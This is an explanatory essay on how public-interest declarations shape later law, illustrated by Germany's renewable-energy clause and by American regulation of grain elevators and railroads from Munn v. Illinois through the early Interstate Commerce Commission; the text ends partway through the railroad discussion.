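# How Declaring a Technology a Matter of Public Interest Changes What Governments and Companies Can Do Later

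## What a public-interest declaration is and how it can have effects

A public-interest declaration is a formal statement by a court, legislature, government or international meeting that an industry or technology concerns the public. Such declarations have covered ports, railroads, grain elevators, electricity, radio, genetic engineering and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Some changed the law immediately, while others had no legal effect and influenced later decisions more slowly, if at all, through people who took them seriously.

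Some public-interest declarations impose duties that courts can enforce, and others impose none. In 1906 the United States Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which made companies that piped oil across state lines common carriers, meaning businesses that must serve everyone on equal and reasonable terms. Pipeline owners had to publish their rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, could replace a rate that it found unreasonable. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on AI. They said AI had the potential to transform human wellbeing, peace and prosperity, and warned that it could do catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duty that a court could enforce, so an AI company could ignore it without breaking the law.

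### Kinds of declaration

A court finding settles a dispute between parties. In 1877, the US Supreme Court found that Chicago's grain elevators were "affected with a public interest", which meant Illinois could cap their charges. From then on, American courts used that phrase for private businesses whose prices and services the state may control.

A legislature can use the words "public interest" in a statute's preamble or in an operative classification, and where they appear matters more than how solemn they sound. A preamble explains why the legislature is acting. Judges may consult it when the rest of the statute is ambiguous, but nobody can sue over a breach of the preamble alone. An operative classification, such as the one in the Hepburn Act, puts a business into a legal category that already has duties attached.

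Member states vote to adopt declarations of the United Nations General Assembly and of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. These declarations are normally recommendations, and states do not ratify them as they would a treaty. Joint statements by leaders, like the one at Bletchley, come from whichever governments attended and usually have no permanent organization behind them. Company pledges come from private firms, but they belong in the same history because governments often ask for these voluntary commitments (public promises that the law does not require) and announce them beside their own statements.

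Much of that history is American and involves a conflict between two constitutional ideas, the police power and due process. The police power is a state's general power to restrict private conduct for public health, safety, morals or welfare. State legislatures relied on it to cap prices or order companies to serve customers. Due process is the guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without proper legal process. From the late nineteenth century, American firms persuaded courts that it limited the content of laws as well as procedure, so a low enough price cap could count as an unlawful taking of property. Declaring that a business concerned the public helped states defend such laws.

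Public utility status is the strongest in American practice. A public utility accepts price control and a duty to serve, usually in return for protection from competition. Common carriers may not have that protection. A trucking firm, for example, can be a common carrier and still compete with many others on the same route.

### Four routes to an effect

A declaration can matter in four ways, and one text may work in several of them at once.

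- It opens a legal power. An agency or legislature can afterwards do something that it had no authority to do before, as the Interstate Commerce Commission could with pipeline rates.
- It adds weight when a court or agency balances interests. Officials had the power already, and the declaration changes how they use it.
- It makes a promise enforceable through some other law. A pledge may bind nobody by itself, but consumer-protection, securities or contract law can penalise a firm that misleads people about what it will do. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a published promise that a company does not keep may be one.
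- It changes what investors, legislators and firms expect. No judge need ever cite the text. Investors may sell shares in an industry they now expect governments to regulate, a legislator may borrow the wording for a bill, and a firm may change its conduct early in the hope of avoiding a stricter rule.

Opening a legal power is the easiest of these effects to verify, because researchers can look for an official act that would have been void without the declaration. Changes in expectations are the hardest to verify, since people rarely record why they expected something.

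### The German renewable-energy clause

Section 2 of Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act, in force since 29 July 2022, is a clear modern example of a declaration that gives an interest more weight when a court or agency balances it against others. Under its first sentence, building and operating renewable power plants is in the "overriding public interest" and serves public security. Under its second, officials should give renewables priority when weighing protected interests against each other, until German electricity is almost greenhouse-gas neutral. That priority does not apply against national or alliance defence.

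Militz and Sailer (2023), in *Das überragende öffentliche Interesse nach § 2 EEG 2023*, trace the phrase "overriding public interest" to a 2011 law on high-voltage transmission lines. A 2020 draft would have declared renewables to be in the "public interest", without the word "overriding", but the provision failed. Legislators thought at the time that the Act already made the importance of renewables clear enough.

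Suppose that a wind farm would harm a protected bird species. German nature-conservation law forbids the harm but lets the agency grant an exception for public security or for compelling reasons of overriding public interest, provided that further conditions are met, including that the species' conservation status does not get worse. Section 2 affects only the public-interest part of this test and leaves the conservation-status condition unchanged. Militz, Otto and Sailer (2026) explain in *Das überragende öffentliche Interesse in der Energiewende* that the words "public interest" oblige the agency to begin weighing, and "overriding" sets a very high starting weight, which the agency can justify simply by citing the clause. Where the law leaves no room for judgement, as with emission limits, section 2 has no effect.

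Courts took a few months to decide what legal force section 2 had. In October 2022 the higher administrative court in Lüneburg left open whether it was more than a statement of policy. In February 2023 the higher administrative court in Greifswald ruled on a wind turbine that needed a permit under monument-protection law, and held that the clause governed individual permits as well as general policy. It found that the federal legislature had already set the weight of the public interest in renewables. Other interests could prevail only in atypical cases, which an agency would have to justify from the particular circumstances. Three months later the higher administrative court in Münster held that the clause also counted when officials weighed a turbine against the landscape and nearby monuments.

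In April 2023, a regional court in Münster even applied the clause to a private dispute over glare from solar panels. Under that approach, neighbours must tolerate more glare than before.

The Federal Constitutional Court cited section 2 as early as September 2022, when it struck down the state of Thuringia's blanket ban on wind turbines in forests. The ruling is weaker evidence of the clause's power than it looks, because the judges based their decision on the state's lack of authority to depart from federal land-use law and mentioned section 2 as a further reason to give wind power weight.

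The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that some authorities continued to put monuments first and that projects failed as a result. Several German states protect monuments in their constitutions, and those authorities could weigh that protection against a federal statute.

Opponents of wind power have the reverse complaint. A legal opinion published by Vernunftkraft Niedersachsen (2026), an association that campaigns against wind farms, holds that a constitutional state must weigh conflicting interests case by case, and that section 2 fixes the result beforehand and makes the weighing a formality. The Greifswald standard gives this some support, since it lets opposing interests prevail only in atypical cases. But the refusals Taylor Wessing describes would be odd if the outcome were settled in advance, and Militz and colleagues read the clause as a relative priority that an agency can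 still overcome with good enough reasons.

A more practical threat to the clause may be that legislators copy it for other interests. Militz and colleagues count about twenty provisions with the same formula in German energy law alone, and legislators have extended it to certain motorways and railways. When two interests are both overriding, that status gives neither an advantage over the other. If the legislature gave the same rank to monuments, species and water, the interests that usually weigh against a wind farm, the advantage for renewables would largely disappear.

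### Theories of what declarations do

Section 2 works because agencies and judges must apply it. They don't have to apply most declarations, but scholars have suggested several ways those declarations might still have effects.

In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) distinguished the law's function of "making statements" from its function of controlling behaviour directly. A littering ban that the police hardly ever enforce may still change what people think of someone who drops a bottle in the park. Sunstein thought expressive laws made most sense as attempts to change social norms, but that legislators should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it sounds.

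Later writers have disagreed about how much of people's obedience to the law penalties explain. Rasmusen (2015), reviewing two books on the subject in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, doubts that fear of punishment is even the typical motive for compliance. If that is right, an unenforceable text could have at least some effect on behavior. But a summit text, which few people outside government read, may not influence people as much as a familiar criminal law does.

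Hard law is rules that a court or agency can enforce, while soft law is agreed statements that others expect states or firms to follow but that no court can enforce directly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who studied agreements between states, treat the difference as one of degree. It depends on how binding the obligation is, how precise the wording is, and how far the parties delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Governments often choose softer law because they can reach agreement sooner, give up less sovereignty, and leave room to learn about a problem that nobody yet understands well.

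Soft (non-binding) texts can also have effects their signatories did not intend. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 deliberately kept it non-binding, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted its human-rights language against their own governments. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes binding and soft law as possible antagonists as well as alternatives and complements, since a government that dislikes a binding rule may promote a soft text to weaken it.

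In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that much regulation reassures a large, unorganised public that someone is dealing with a problem, while small, organised groups go on getting the material benefits. Once people feel reassured, they stop pressing, so the symbol can replace the action it seemed to promise. Edelman's examples included American antitrust and utility regulation, so the argument applies even to statutes with an agency behind them.

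If Abbott and Snidal are right, at least some vague declarations should gain precise wording and an enforcing body over the following years, as governments learn. If Edelman is right, public attention should fade and firms should carry on much as before.

### The difficulty of proving cause

Even if a binding rule follows a declaration, it may have been coming anyway. Section 2 illustrates the problem well because much of its operation is on record. Its effect on particular judgments is fairly plain, since the Greifswald judges cited the clause and explained what it changed. Its effect on the amount of wind and solar power in Germany is less clear. Grid operators' forecasts, cited by the power company EnBW (2026), put output from subsidised renewable plants at 241 terawatt-hours for 2023 and 329 for 2026. EnBW calls the clause a central instrument for faster expansion and credits it with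 reducing legal uncertainty. That is some evidence of changed expectations, but EnBW builds wind farms and wants to keep the clause in the reform of the Act, which the government has since put before parliament.

Other developments coincided with the declaration. In the bill that contained section 2, the government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that expanding renewable power also required changes to planning, building, permitting and species-protection law. Russia's war against Ukraine had made renewable power a matter of national security. In *‘(Overriding) Public Interest’ as an Indicator for Changing Premises*, Thierjung finds a close correlation between a government's regulatory ambitions and its use of the term "public interest" in energy law. If so, people later credit the declaration with the success of a policy that partly produced it.

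*Neue Studie* (2026), from Stiftung Umweltenergierecht, the research foundation that published the German studies, concedes that the clause permits nothing that would have been impossible without it. Lawyers had largely accepted the public interest in renewables before 2022, but in January 2020 the higher administrative court in Kassel and the administrative court in Gießen took opposite views on whether wind turbines served public security for the purpose of a species exception. Section 2 settled that question. It therefore most likely has a modest effect, helping agencies justify contested permits more quickly and with less legal risk, and the growth in output mostly needs other explanations.

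The evidence that declarations have effects is even weaker when they carry no legal consequence. Governments tend to declare an industry a public concern when they already mean to regulate it, and a war, scandal or price rise often prompts both the declaration and the rule. George Downs and two colleagues argued similarly in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because they agreed to do what they would have done anyway. Firms also make cause and effect harder to identify by changing their conduct before an expected rule is adopted.

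Some evidence can help show whether a declaration led to later rules. A statute that borrows the declaration's wording suggests that it did, while a similar industry that came under the same rules without a declaration suggests that they might have come anyway. For listed companies, an event study can estimate the effect of the news from share-price movements that the wider market does not explain, provided investors did not expect the announcement.

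The same questions therefore apply to each case, from the English ports to the AI summits. Who made the declaration, and could that body bind anyone? What legal consequences, if any, did the declaration have? What did regulators and firms do afterwards that they had not done before? What else could explain the change, such as a crisis, a bill already in draft or the firms' own commercial interest?

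## Ports, railroads and grain elevators up to 1877

### Hale's wharf

American judges took the phrase "affected with a public interest" from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted his treatise on harbours, *De Portibus Maris* ("On the Ports of the Sea"), at length in *Munn v. Illinois*, its 1877 ruling on Chicago's grain elevators. Hale wrote that anyone may set up a wharf or crane in a port and charge whatever customers will agree to. But if everyone landing goods has to use the same wharf, either because the Crown has licensed no other or because no other exists, as can happen in a new port, its owner may charge only reasonable and moderate rates. Hale's reason was that the wharf and crane are then "affected with a public interest" and "cease to be juris privati only", meaning they are no longer purely a matter of private right.

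Hale compared the wharf to a street that someone lays out among new houses on private land. The owner keeps the land, but the public now has an interest in the street. Ferries came under a similar rule. Nobody could run one for the general public without a royal charter or immemorial custom, and a ferryman who neglected the boat or charged an unreasonable toll could be fined.

A wharf's public status followed from its owner's position in the port, without any declaration by king or parliament, and a merchant could ask a court to apply it. An English court applied Hale's rule to warehouses in 1810, in *Allnutt v. Inglis*. Parliament had allowed importers to store wine with the London Dock Company before paying duty on it, and no other warehouse in the port could take the wine on those terms. When a merchant offered the company a reasonable rent, it insisted on its own published rates. Lord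 Ellenborough, the chief justice, agreed that owners may generally set their own prices, but he held that a company with a monopoly of premises the public had a right to use must serve on reasonable terms. If the Crown later extended the privilege to other warehouses, the company might be free of that obligation.

The London company owed its monopoly to Parliament. Hale's example of the only wharf in a new port suggests that a monopoly that arose by accident, without any grant, could bring the same duty. Two generations later the Chicago elevator owners and the state of Illinois disputed this point.

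### Railroads as public highways

In the United States, public status at first helped the companies that had it. A railroad needs a continuous strip of land, and one farmer who refuses to sell can block it. States could use eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public use on payment, but landowners objected that a railroad company was a private business run for profit. In *Beekman v. Saratoga and Schenectady Railroad* (1831), New York's chancellor, Reuben Walworth, rejected the objection because the company had to carry the public. He added that the legislature could limit the company's tolls, as it did for ferries and mills, unless it had given up that power by contract.

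The same argument helped companies raise money. Towns and counties that wanted a line issued bonds to pay for it and taxed residents to repay the bonds. Taxpayers sued, arguing that a government may tax only for public purposes and that a private railroad was not one. In 1870 the Michigan Supreme Court, in an opinion by the constitutional scholar Thomas Cooley, held that a township could not tax people to support a privately owned railroad. Wisconsin's highest court took a similar view that year. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Olcott v. Supervisors* (1872), a suit over aid that Fond du Lac County in Wisconsin had promised to a railroad. Justice William Strong wrote that it did not matter who built or owned the line: "Though the ownership is private the use is public."

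A company that had taken farmland and tax money on the ground that it served the public could not easily argue later that its charges were a private matter. *Property, Liberty, and the Rights of the Community* (Kens, 2011) cites the historian Harry Scheiber's point that Cooley and Justice Stephen Field wanted to restrict tax support for railroads partly because they understood that such support would help to justify more regulation.

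### The Granger laws

Merchants in small Midwestern towns led the call for state control of railroads in the late 1860s. Farmers joined them through the Grange, an association founded in 1867, so the resulting statutes became known as the Granger laws. Historians think the farmers' part in them has probably been exaggerated. Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin set up railroad commissions, capped rates and banned discrimination between customers. An Illinois law stopped companies from charging more for a short haul from a small town than for a long haul between commercial centres.

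Supporters of these laws based their case on the companies' public origins. At the Illinois constitutional convention of 1869 and 1870, the delegate Henry Wells argued that railroads held their charters subject to the rights of the people, who as sovereign could set reasonable tolls. Reuben Benjamin, a lawyer from Bloomington, said that a legislature was only the people's agent and could not bargain those rights away. The delegates then declared railways public highways in the new constitution and directed the legislature to set reasonable maximum rates for them.

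The railroads' lawyers answered that a charter was a contract, which the federal Constitution forbids states to impair, and that this contract included the right to set rates. Kens thinks they must have known how weak this argument was under existing doctrine. In *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad v. Iowa*, one of eight related rulings called the Granger Cases, the charter did not specify who would set rates. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that the companies had received "extraordinary powers" so that they could serve the public better, and that legislatures could therefore control their fares unless a charter protected them. In *Peik*, the Chicago and North Western had an express right to set rates but still lost, because the state had reserved the power to amend the charter.

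Some of the companies' lawyers wanted a broader rule that would prevent any legislature from regulating rates. They looked to the due process guarantee, which the Fourteenth Amendment had extended to the states in 1868. In 1874 James Walker, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, told his lawyers to make every effort in one such suit and asked whether the amendment would let them move it into federal court. But the railroads had charters, and most judges could decide their cases based on those. Of the eight Granger Cases, only *Munn v. Illinois* involved a business with no charter or special grant from the state.

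### Chicago's elevators and the 1870 constitution

Chicago in the 1870s was the largest grain market in the world. Trains brought wheat and corn from seven or eight western states, and most of it went on by ship across the Great Lakes. The elevators, steam-powered warehouses that each held between 300,000 and a million bushels, stood between the railway track and the harbour. Little grain could bypass them because, according to American Heritage, rail connections made direct shipment to the East difficult or impossible. Elevator firms mixed different owners' grain of the same grade and gave each owner a receipt for the quantity, which traders passed around almost like banknotes.

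Munn & Scott was among the largest of these firms. According to American Heritage, it built its first Chicago elevator in 1856, with room for 200,000 bushels, and over the next decade expanded to four elevators with a combined capacity of 2.7 million. Its senior partner, Ira Munn, served as president of the Chicago Board of Trade, the grain merchants' exchange. By 1874 the city had fourteen elevators with about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all. Every January the firms agreed on the year's storage rates and published them in the newspapers. Lawyers for Illinois also described a "pooling" system, in which firms divided their net profits by storage capacity, regardless of how much grain each handled.

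High prices were only one of the complaints. Shippers said that the elevators recorded short weights and graded good grain too low, and traders said that firms overstated how much grain they held and refused inspection. The Board of Trade was the strongest supporter of regulation. It mainly wanted uniform inspection and, by Kens's account, treated rates as secondary.

The convention dealt with these complaints in Article XIII of the new constitution. Its opening section declared "all elevators or storehouses" where people paid to store grain or other property to be public warehouses. Warehouses in cities of at least 100,000 people had to post weekly statements of their stocks and outstanding receipts. Owners of stored grain could examine the grain and the books. Railroads had to deliver grain to whichever elevator the shipper chose, if their track could reach it. The legislature had to pass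 laws for inspection and against fraudulent receipts. The article did not limit prices.

The legislature added one in April 1871, in an act "to give effect to" the article. The act sorted public warehouses into three classes and put the heaviest obligations on class A, which covered elevators that mixed grain in cities of at least 100,000 people. Only Chicago was large enough. A class A operator needed a licence from the county's circuit court and had to post a $10,000 bond. It could charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage and half a cent for each further fifteen days. The elevators had been charging two cents for the first twenty days and half a cent for each further ten, so the charge for storing a bushel for sixty days would have fallen from four cents to three. The charge for grain that left within twenty days did not change.

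Munn & Scott kept charging the old rates and did not get a licence. The state prosecuted the firm in June 1872, and the criminal court in Chicago fined it $100. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1873, by three votes to two, in *Ira Y. Munn v. The People of the State of Illinois*. Chief Justice Sidney Breese rejected the argument that customers had agreed to the higher rates. He wrote that customers facing a combination that shut out all competition "had no consent to give".

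### The arguments in *Munn v. Illinois*

The owners' lawyers, William Goudy and John Jewett, told the federal Supreme Court that property is worth nothing apart from its use and income. They argued that if the legislature could fix the income, it could reduce it to nothing, and the owner would lose the property without a formal seizure. They relied on a recent case in which the Court had ordered compensation for a landowner who still held title to land that a dam had flooded. They added that Munn & Scott had built the North-western Elevator with its own money in 1862, years before the act.

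Illinois could cite its constitution, which called the elevators public, but the owners argued that a legislature could not make a private business public by renaming it. Merchants and blacksmiths, they said, do not become public merchants and public blacksmiths by serving the public. They added that if renaming were enough, the due process guarantee would protect only those businesses that no majority had yet declared public. The owners therefore told the Court that the provisions of the Illinois constitution did not affect the questions before it.

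They also claimed that only Congress could regulate the elevators, because these were part of interstate commerce. To support this, Goudy described how the grain of the West had to pass through Chicago, the "gateway of commerce", on its way to the eastern states. The description helped their argument about Congress's powers but greatly weakened their claim that the business was private.

James Edsall, the Illinois attorney general, compared the elevators to common carriers and ferries. People who reach a river must deal with the ferryman, so they accept whatever terms he offers unless the law limits them. Edsall argued that the law may fix the prices of anyone in that position who follows a public calling. The state's lawyers defended "public" as an accurate description of how the elevators worked, and did not claim that the 1870 declaration had made them public.

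### Waite's opinion and Field's dissent

The Court upheld the act in March 1877 by seven votes to two. Waite began by presuming that a statute is valid unless it is clearly unconstitutional. He then noted that English and American lawmakers had long set maximum prices for ferries, carriers, cab drivers, bakers, millers, wharf owners and innkeepers. In 1820 Congress had let the city of Washington regulate charges at private wharves and the fees of chimney sweeps. Before the Fourteenth Amendment, he wrote, nobody had supposed that such laws necessarily took property without due process, and he did not think the amendment had changed this. He conceded that price laws might do so "under some circumstances".

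Hale supplied the principle behind these examples. In Waite's version, property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use makes it "of public consequence" and affects "the community at large". Someone who devotes property to such a use grants the public an interest in it and must accept public control for as long as the use continues.

Waite then applied the principle to the elevators, accepting the account in the owners' own brief. Nine firms controlled the gateway through which the grain of the West had to pass, and they agreed on prices every year, so the business could be a "virtual" monopoly. Waite found it hard to see why these firms did not exercise a kind of public office if an innkeeper or a cab driver did. In reply to the objection about renaming, he wrote that the Illinois constitution and the statute might not be able to make the business public, but that it was public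 "by the facts".

The owners also argued that even if the state could require reasonable charges, judges should decide what was reasonable. Waite replied that legislatures had customarily done so, and that a common-law rule requiring reasonable prices was already a form of price regulation, which a statute could make more exact. Owners who feared abuse by the legislature, he wrote, should turn "to the polls, not to the courts". The decision took the doctrine well beyond Hale and Ellenborough. Under their rule, a court would have judged a particular charge, whereas Illinois had fixed a maximum charge in advance.

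Justice Joseph Bradley brought Hale to Waite's attention in a private memorandum, *Outline of my views on the subject of the Granger Cases*, which described unrestricted monopolies of necessities as "a canker in any society". Four years earlier Bradley had dissented when the Court upheld a Louisiana law that made New Orleans butchers work in a single company's slaughterhouse, arguing that the Fourteenth Amendment protected people's freedom to follow a trade. He saw Chicago's grain elevators as a threat to the same freedom.

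Field dissented, and Strong, who had written the *Olcott* opinion, agreed with him. Field wrote that there was "no magic in the language" that could turn a private business into a public one. He argued that a tailor's shop would stay private even if the state declared it a public workshop, just as a colour would not change if it were given a new name.

In Munn v. Illinois (1877), Chief Justice Waite and Justice Field disagreed about which facts make a business public. Field accepted only a privilege from government or the owner's dedication of the property to public use. He explained the older examples of regulated businesses by the privileges they held, such as a ferry's franchise or a cab driver's reserved stand on the public street. Chicago's grain elevators had received no privilege from Illinois, so in his view the state had no grant to attach conditions to. It could still stop the elevators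 from endangering their neighbours, but he did not consider their prices a danger of that kind.

Field also warned that Waite's definition had no limit. He argued that the public has at least as much interest in housing as in grain storage, so on the majority's reasoning a legislature could fix every rent. It could also fix the price of books, cloth, machinery or anything else "from a calico gown to a city mansion". This was his best argument, because Waite's definition covered any use of property with consequences for the community. The facts Waite described, a bottleneck controlled by a few cooperating firms, would have supported a fairly narrow test.

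In April 1877 Jewett petitioned the Court to rehear the case and devoted many pages to Hale. Ferries differed from warehouses, he wrote, because the Crown had always controlled the right to run a ferry but had never controlled warehousing. He argued that Hale's comparison with a street referred to owners who chose to open their property to the public. He added that Hale had written elsewhere that someone who made a private stream navigable could close it again, unless it had become public through common expense, public authority or long use. He also pointed out that the London Dock Company had accepted a monopoly from Parliament.

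The petition is strong on *Allnutt v. Inglis*, where the judges did stress the legal monopoly, but weaker on the wharf. Hale named the lack of any other wharf as a reason for the duty separate from the Crown's licence, and a wharf can be the only one in a new port even if no one has granted it a monopoly. Waite's reading therefore has real support in Hale's text.

### Who decides what is public

Because Waite gave several reasons, later lawyers could draw two incompatible rules from the opinion. On one reading, legislatures decide which businesses are public. Waite wrote that if any state of facts could justify the act, the Court must presume that those facts existed when the legislature passed it. A court applying that rule would need only a plausible justification, not evidence about Chicago, so it would hardly ever overturn a legislature's judgement.

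On the other reading, a business is public "by the facts", so a legislature can be wrong about it and judges must check for themselves. Waite spent several paragraphs examining the number of elevators, who controlled them and how they set prices. He also conceded that some price laws could violate due process.

Macey and Richardson show in *The Public Law of Public Utilities* that both sides in the regulatory disputes of the next sixty years claimed *Munn* as their authority. Progressive reformers argued that the legislature should decide which businesses were affected with a public interest. Judges who opposed regulation confined the category to trades that the common law had already regulated and firms with a government privilege. That is a strange reading of *Munn*, since Waite upheld the act although he could find no precedent for a statute quite like it and the elevators had no government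 privilege. It is much closer to Field's dissent. Courts disputed the point until the New Deal, and in the meantime they also began to limit how low a state could set rates.

### What the 1870 declaration contributed

Illinois did not need the declaration to overcome the federal due process objection. Waite based the state's authority on the police power and the facts of the grain trade, and Field thought the label worthless. Similarly, the Court upheld Iowa's railroad rate law because the companies were carriers with public grants, and it needed no declaration in Iowa's constitution to do so.

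The legislature did not treat the label as enough to justify price control. Article XIII covered every storehouse in Illinois that charged for storage, including a small-town shed that held furniture, but the price cap applied only to class A elevators in Chicago, where the owners had market power. The delegates had told the legislature to set maximum rates for railroads but had not asked for a cap on storage charges.

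The declaration did matter in other ways. The 1871 act took its definition of a public warehouse from Article XIII, and its title described it as an act to give effect to that article, which is good evidence that the article led to the act. The article also required the legislature to act on inspection and fraud, so opponents could not simply let the subject drop. Waite also took the presence of such rules in the Illinois constitution as evidence that something had happened in the grain trade to make the people of the state think remedies against monopoly appropriate. This role is weaker than that of the German renewable-energy clause, because German judges must give that clause weight, while Waite was free to draw his own conclusions.

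Article XIII may have counted for more in the state courts. The Caucus Blog's *Clothed with a public interest* (2020) reports that Breese based his ruling on it. In Field's summary, however, the ruling rests mainly on the argument that a price cap does not deprive owners of property as long as they keep title and possession. Breese's remarks about customers who had no choice suggest that market power also influenced him.

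Pressure from merchants, shippers and farmers who wanted honest weights, inspection and lower charges best explains both the declaration and the act. Without Article XIII they would probably still have obtained a warehouse law, since the legislature's power did not depend on it, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. The word "public" also did little by itself to change prices. According to the agreed facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's report, Munn & Scott obeyed every provision of the act except those on the licence, the bond and the price. In January 1872, more than a year after voters had approved the new constitution, the elevator firms' published rates were still above the legal maximum.

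## Railroads under regulation, 1877 to 1920

After the Granger Cases, courts continued to treat railroads as public highways, and few lawyers argued otherwise. The disputes were now about which government could regulate them on that basis and how much regulation judges would allow.

### *Wabash* and the Interstate Commerce Act

Illinois prosecuted the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific railroad over two carloads of goods bound for New York City. The company had charged one shipper 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria and another 25 cents from Gilman, although Gilman is 86 miles nearer New York. State law treated such a difference as evidence of unjust discrimination. Railroads often priced this way because several companies competed for traffic between major terminals such as Chicago and the eastern ports, while many small towns had only one railroad, which could charge monopoly prices (Gilligan,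 Marshall and Weingast, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, 1987).

The company's lawyers, including William Goudy, who had represented the elevator owners in *Munn*, argued that only Congress could regulate a journey between states. Goudy had lost with a similar argument in 1877, but this time it succeeded. In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, decided in October 1886, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the whole trip was interstate commerce, including the miles inside Illinois, so no state could control its price, even though Congress had done nothing. Illinois could still regulate trips within its borders, such as one from Cairo to Chicago. Justice Samuel Miller admitted that general language in *Munn* and the related railroad cases could support the opposite view.

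States could therefore no longer control interstate rates, and Congress had never done so. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, the law Congress eventually passed followed more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* gives much of the credit to a Senate committee that held hearings and reported in 1886. Gilligan and colleagues put more weight on *Wabash*. Short-haul shippers had more influence in the House and railroads had more in the Senate, and the two chambers had blocked each other for a decade, yet they compromised within six weeks of the ruling. Both explanations can be right, since the committee's work made a law likely at some point and the ruling made it urgent.

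The U.S. Congress's *Interstate Commerce Act* became law in February 1887. It covered common carriers that moved passengers or goods between states by rail, and it required their charges to be "reasonable and just", as the common law already did. The more specific rules were new in federal law:

- Section 4, the short-haul rule, banned a higher charge for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".
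- Section 5 banned pooling, in which competing railroads shared out their traffic or earnings.
- Section 6 made companies publish their rates, charge exactly those rates and give ten days' notice of any increase. They could cut rates without notice.

The Act also created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to investigate complaints. Anyone could complain, even without having lost money. The Commission could not set rates. If it found a violation, it sent the company a notice to stop or to compensate the shipper. If the company refused, the Commission or the shipper had to petition a federal court, where the company could try to rebut the Commission's findings. Shippers could instead sue for damages. A wilful violation carried a fine of up to $5,000.

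### Judges and the fair return

Minnesota gave its railroad commission more power than the federal one had. The state commission could replace a company's rate with one it considered equal and reasonable. Minnesota's highest court ruled that the commission's rate was final, so judges could not review whether it was reasonable. The Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul railroad challenged this system in a dispute over the charge for carrying milk.

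In *Chicago &c. Railway Co. v. Minnesota* (1890), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute, read that way, violated due process. Justice Samuel Blatchford objected partly because the law did not require notice, a hearing or a chance to call witnesses. He went further and called the reasonableness of a rate "eminently a question for judicial investigation". He reasoned that a company that could neither charge reasonable rates nor ask a judge to examine the question would lose the lawful use of its property.

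Justice Bradley wrote in dissent that the majority had practically overruled *Munn*, in which Waite had told owners to take their complaints to the voters. Miller joined the majority with some hesitation and proposed a looser test, under which courts would intervene only if a rate was low enough to practically destroy the value of the property or high enough to disregard the public's rights altogether.

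The U.S. Supreme Court still had to decide how low states could set rates. In 1893, Nebraska cut railroads' local freight rates by an average of 29.5%. The state pointed out that Iowa's rates were lower still. It also argued that judges should consider all of a company's business, since the cut would reduce each company's total earnings in Nebraska by only 1.5% to 4.5%. Justice John Marshall Harlan rejected both arguments in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898). Iowa had 230 people for each mile of railroad and Nebraska only 190, so a Nebraska line had less traffic to cover its costs. And because a state controlled only local rates, it had to justify them by the profits on local traffic alone. *Wabash* had therefore left states unable to set interstate rates or to use interstate profits to justify local ones.

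The Chicago, Burlington and Quincy shows how much depended on this choice. By its auditors' figures, it took in about $1.85 million from local freight in Nebraska in 1892. The new rates would have cut that by $547,000, leaving only about $85,000 after operating expenses, before any interest or dividends. Harlan concluded that most of the other companies would have lost money.

The railroads had asked for rates high enough to cover operating expenses, interest on all their debts and a dividend on all their stock. Harlan refused, because a company could then inflate its capital and make the public pay for it. He wrote that a railroad was a public highway and performed "a function of the State", but that its owners were entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property they used for the public. To find that value, a court should consider the original cost, later improvements, the present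 cost of construction, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, its probable earnings under the disputed rates and its operating expenses. Harlan did not explain how to weigh these against each other.

At least two items on the list are circular. If a line earns $60,000 a year and investors expect a 6% return, they will value it at $1 million, and its rates will look exactly fair. If the state then cuts rates so that earnings fall to $30,000, investors will value the line at $500,000, and the new rates will look exactly fair too. A judge who relied on market value could therefore approve almost any rate, while one who relied on construction costs might protect a line that nobody should have built. Courts argued over such valuations until 1944.

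Public status had exposed companies to price control, but now it also let them go to court to protect their profits. According to Macey and Richardson, this doctrine gave utilities a special right to challenge regulation under due process, a right that rests on a distinction between public and private business that courts have otherwise abandoned.

### The Commission's defeats and the Hepburn Act

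In its first years the Interstate Commerce Commission applied the short-haul rule strictly. Railroads asked for exemptions, and it granted some temporarily but extended none. It later boasted that flagrant cases of railroads charging more for a short haul than a long one had disappeared outside parts of the Southeast.

The courts then weakened the rule by how they interpreted the phrase "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". In 1897, in a case against the Alabama Midland railroad, the Supreme Court held that competition from boats at the more distant point made the circumstances dissimilar, so the company could charge more for the shorter haul. Railroads usually charged less for long hauls because of competition at the distant terminal, so this exception removed much of the rule. A 1935 study by R. Dewey, which Gilligan and colleagues follow, dates effective control to 1887–1897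 and describes the rule as "emasculated" from 1897 to 1910.

The Commission did no better over the level of rates. Railroads that disobeyed its rate orders won 32 of the 35 cases that reached a federal court, according to a 2015 article in *Regulation*, a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute. The figure comes from Hugo Meyer, a University of Chicago economist, who cited it in 1905 in praise of the judges. Meyer relied on work by the earlier economist Frank Taussig, who had pointed out that most of a railroad's costs, such as track and stations, are shared by all of its traffic. A railroad that charges less to customers who would otherwise ship by boat, and more to those who would not, can fill its trains and spread those costs over more freight. If that is right, the higher price at Gilman did not by itself prove excessive profit. A better test would compare the railroad's total revenue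 with its total costs.

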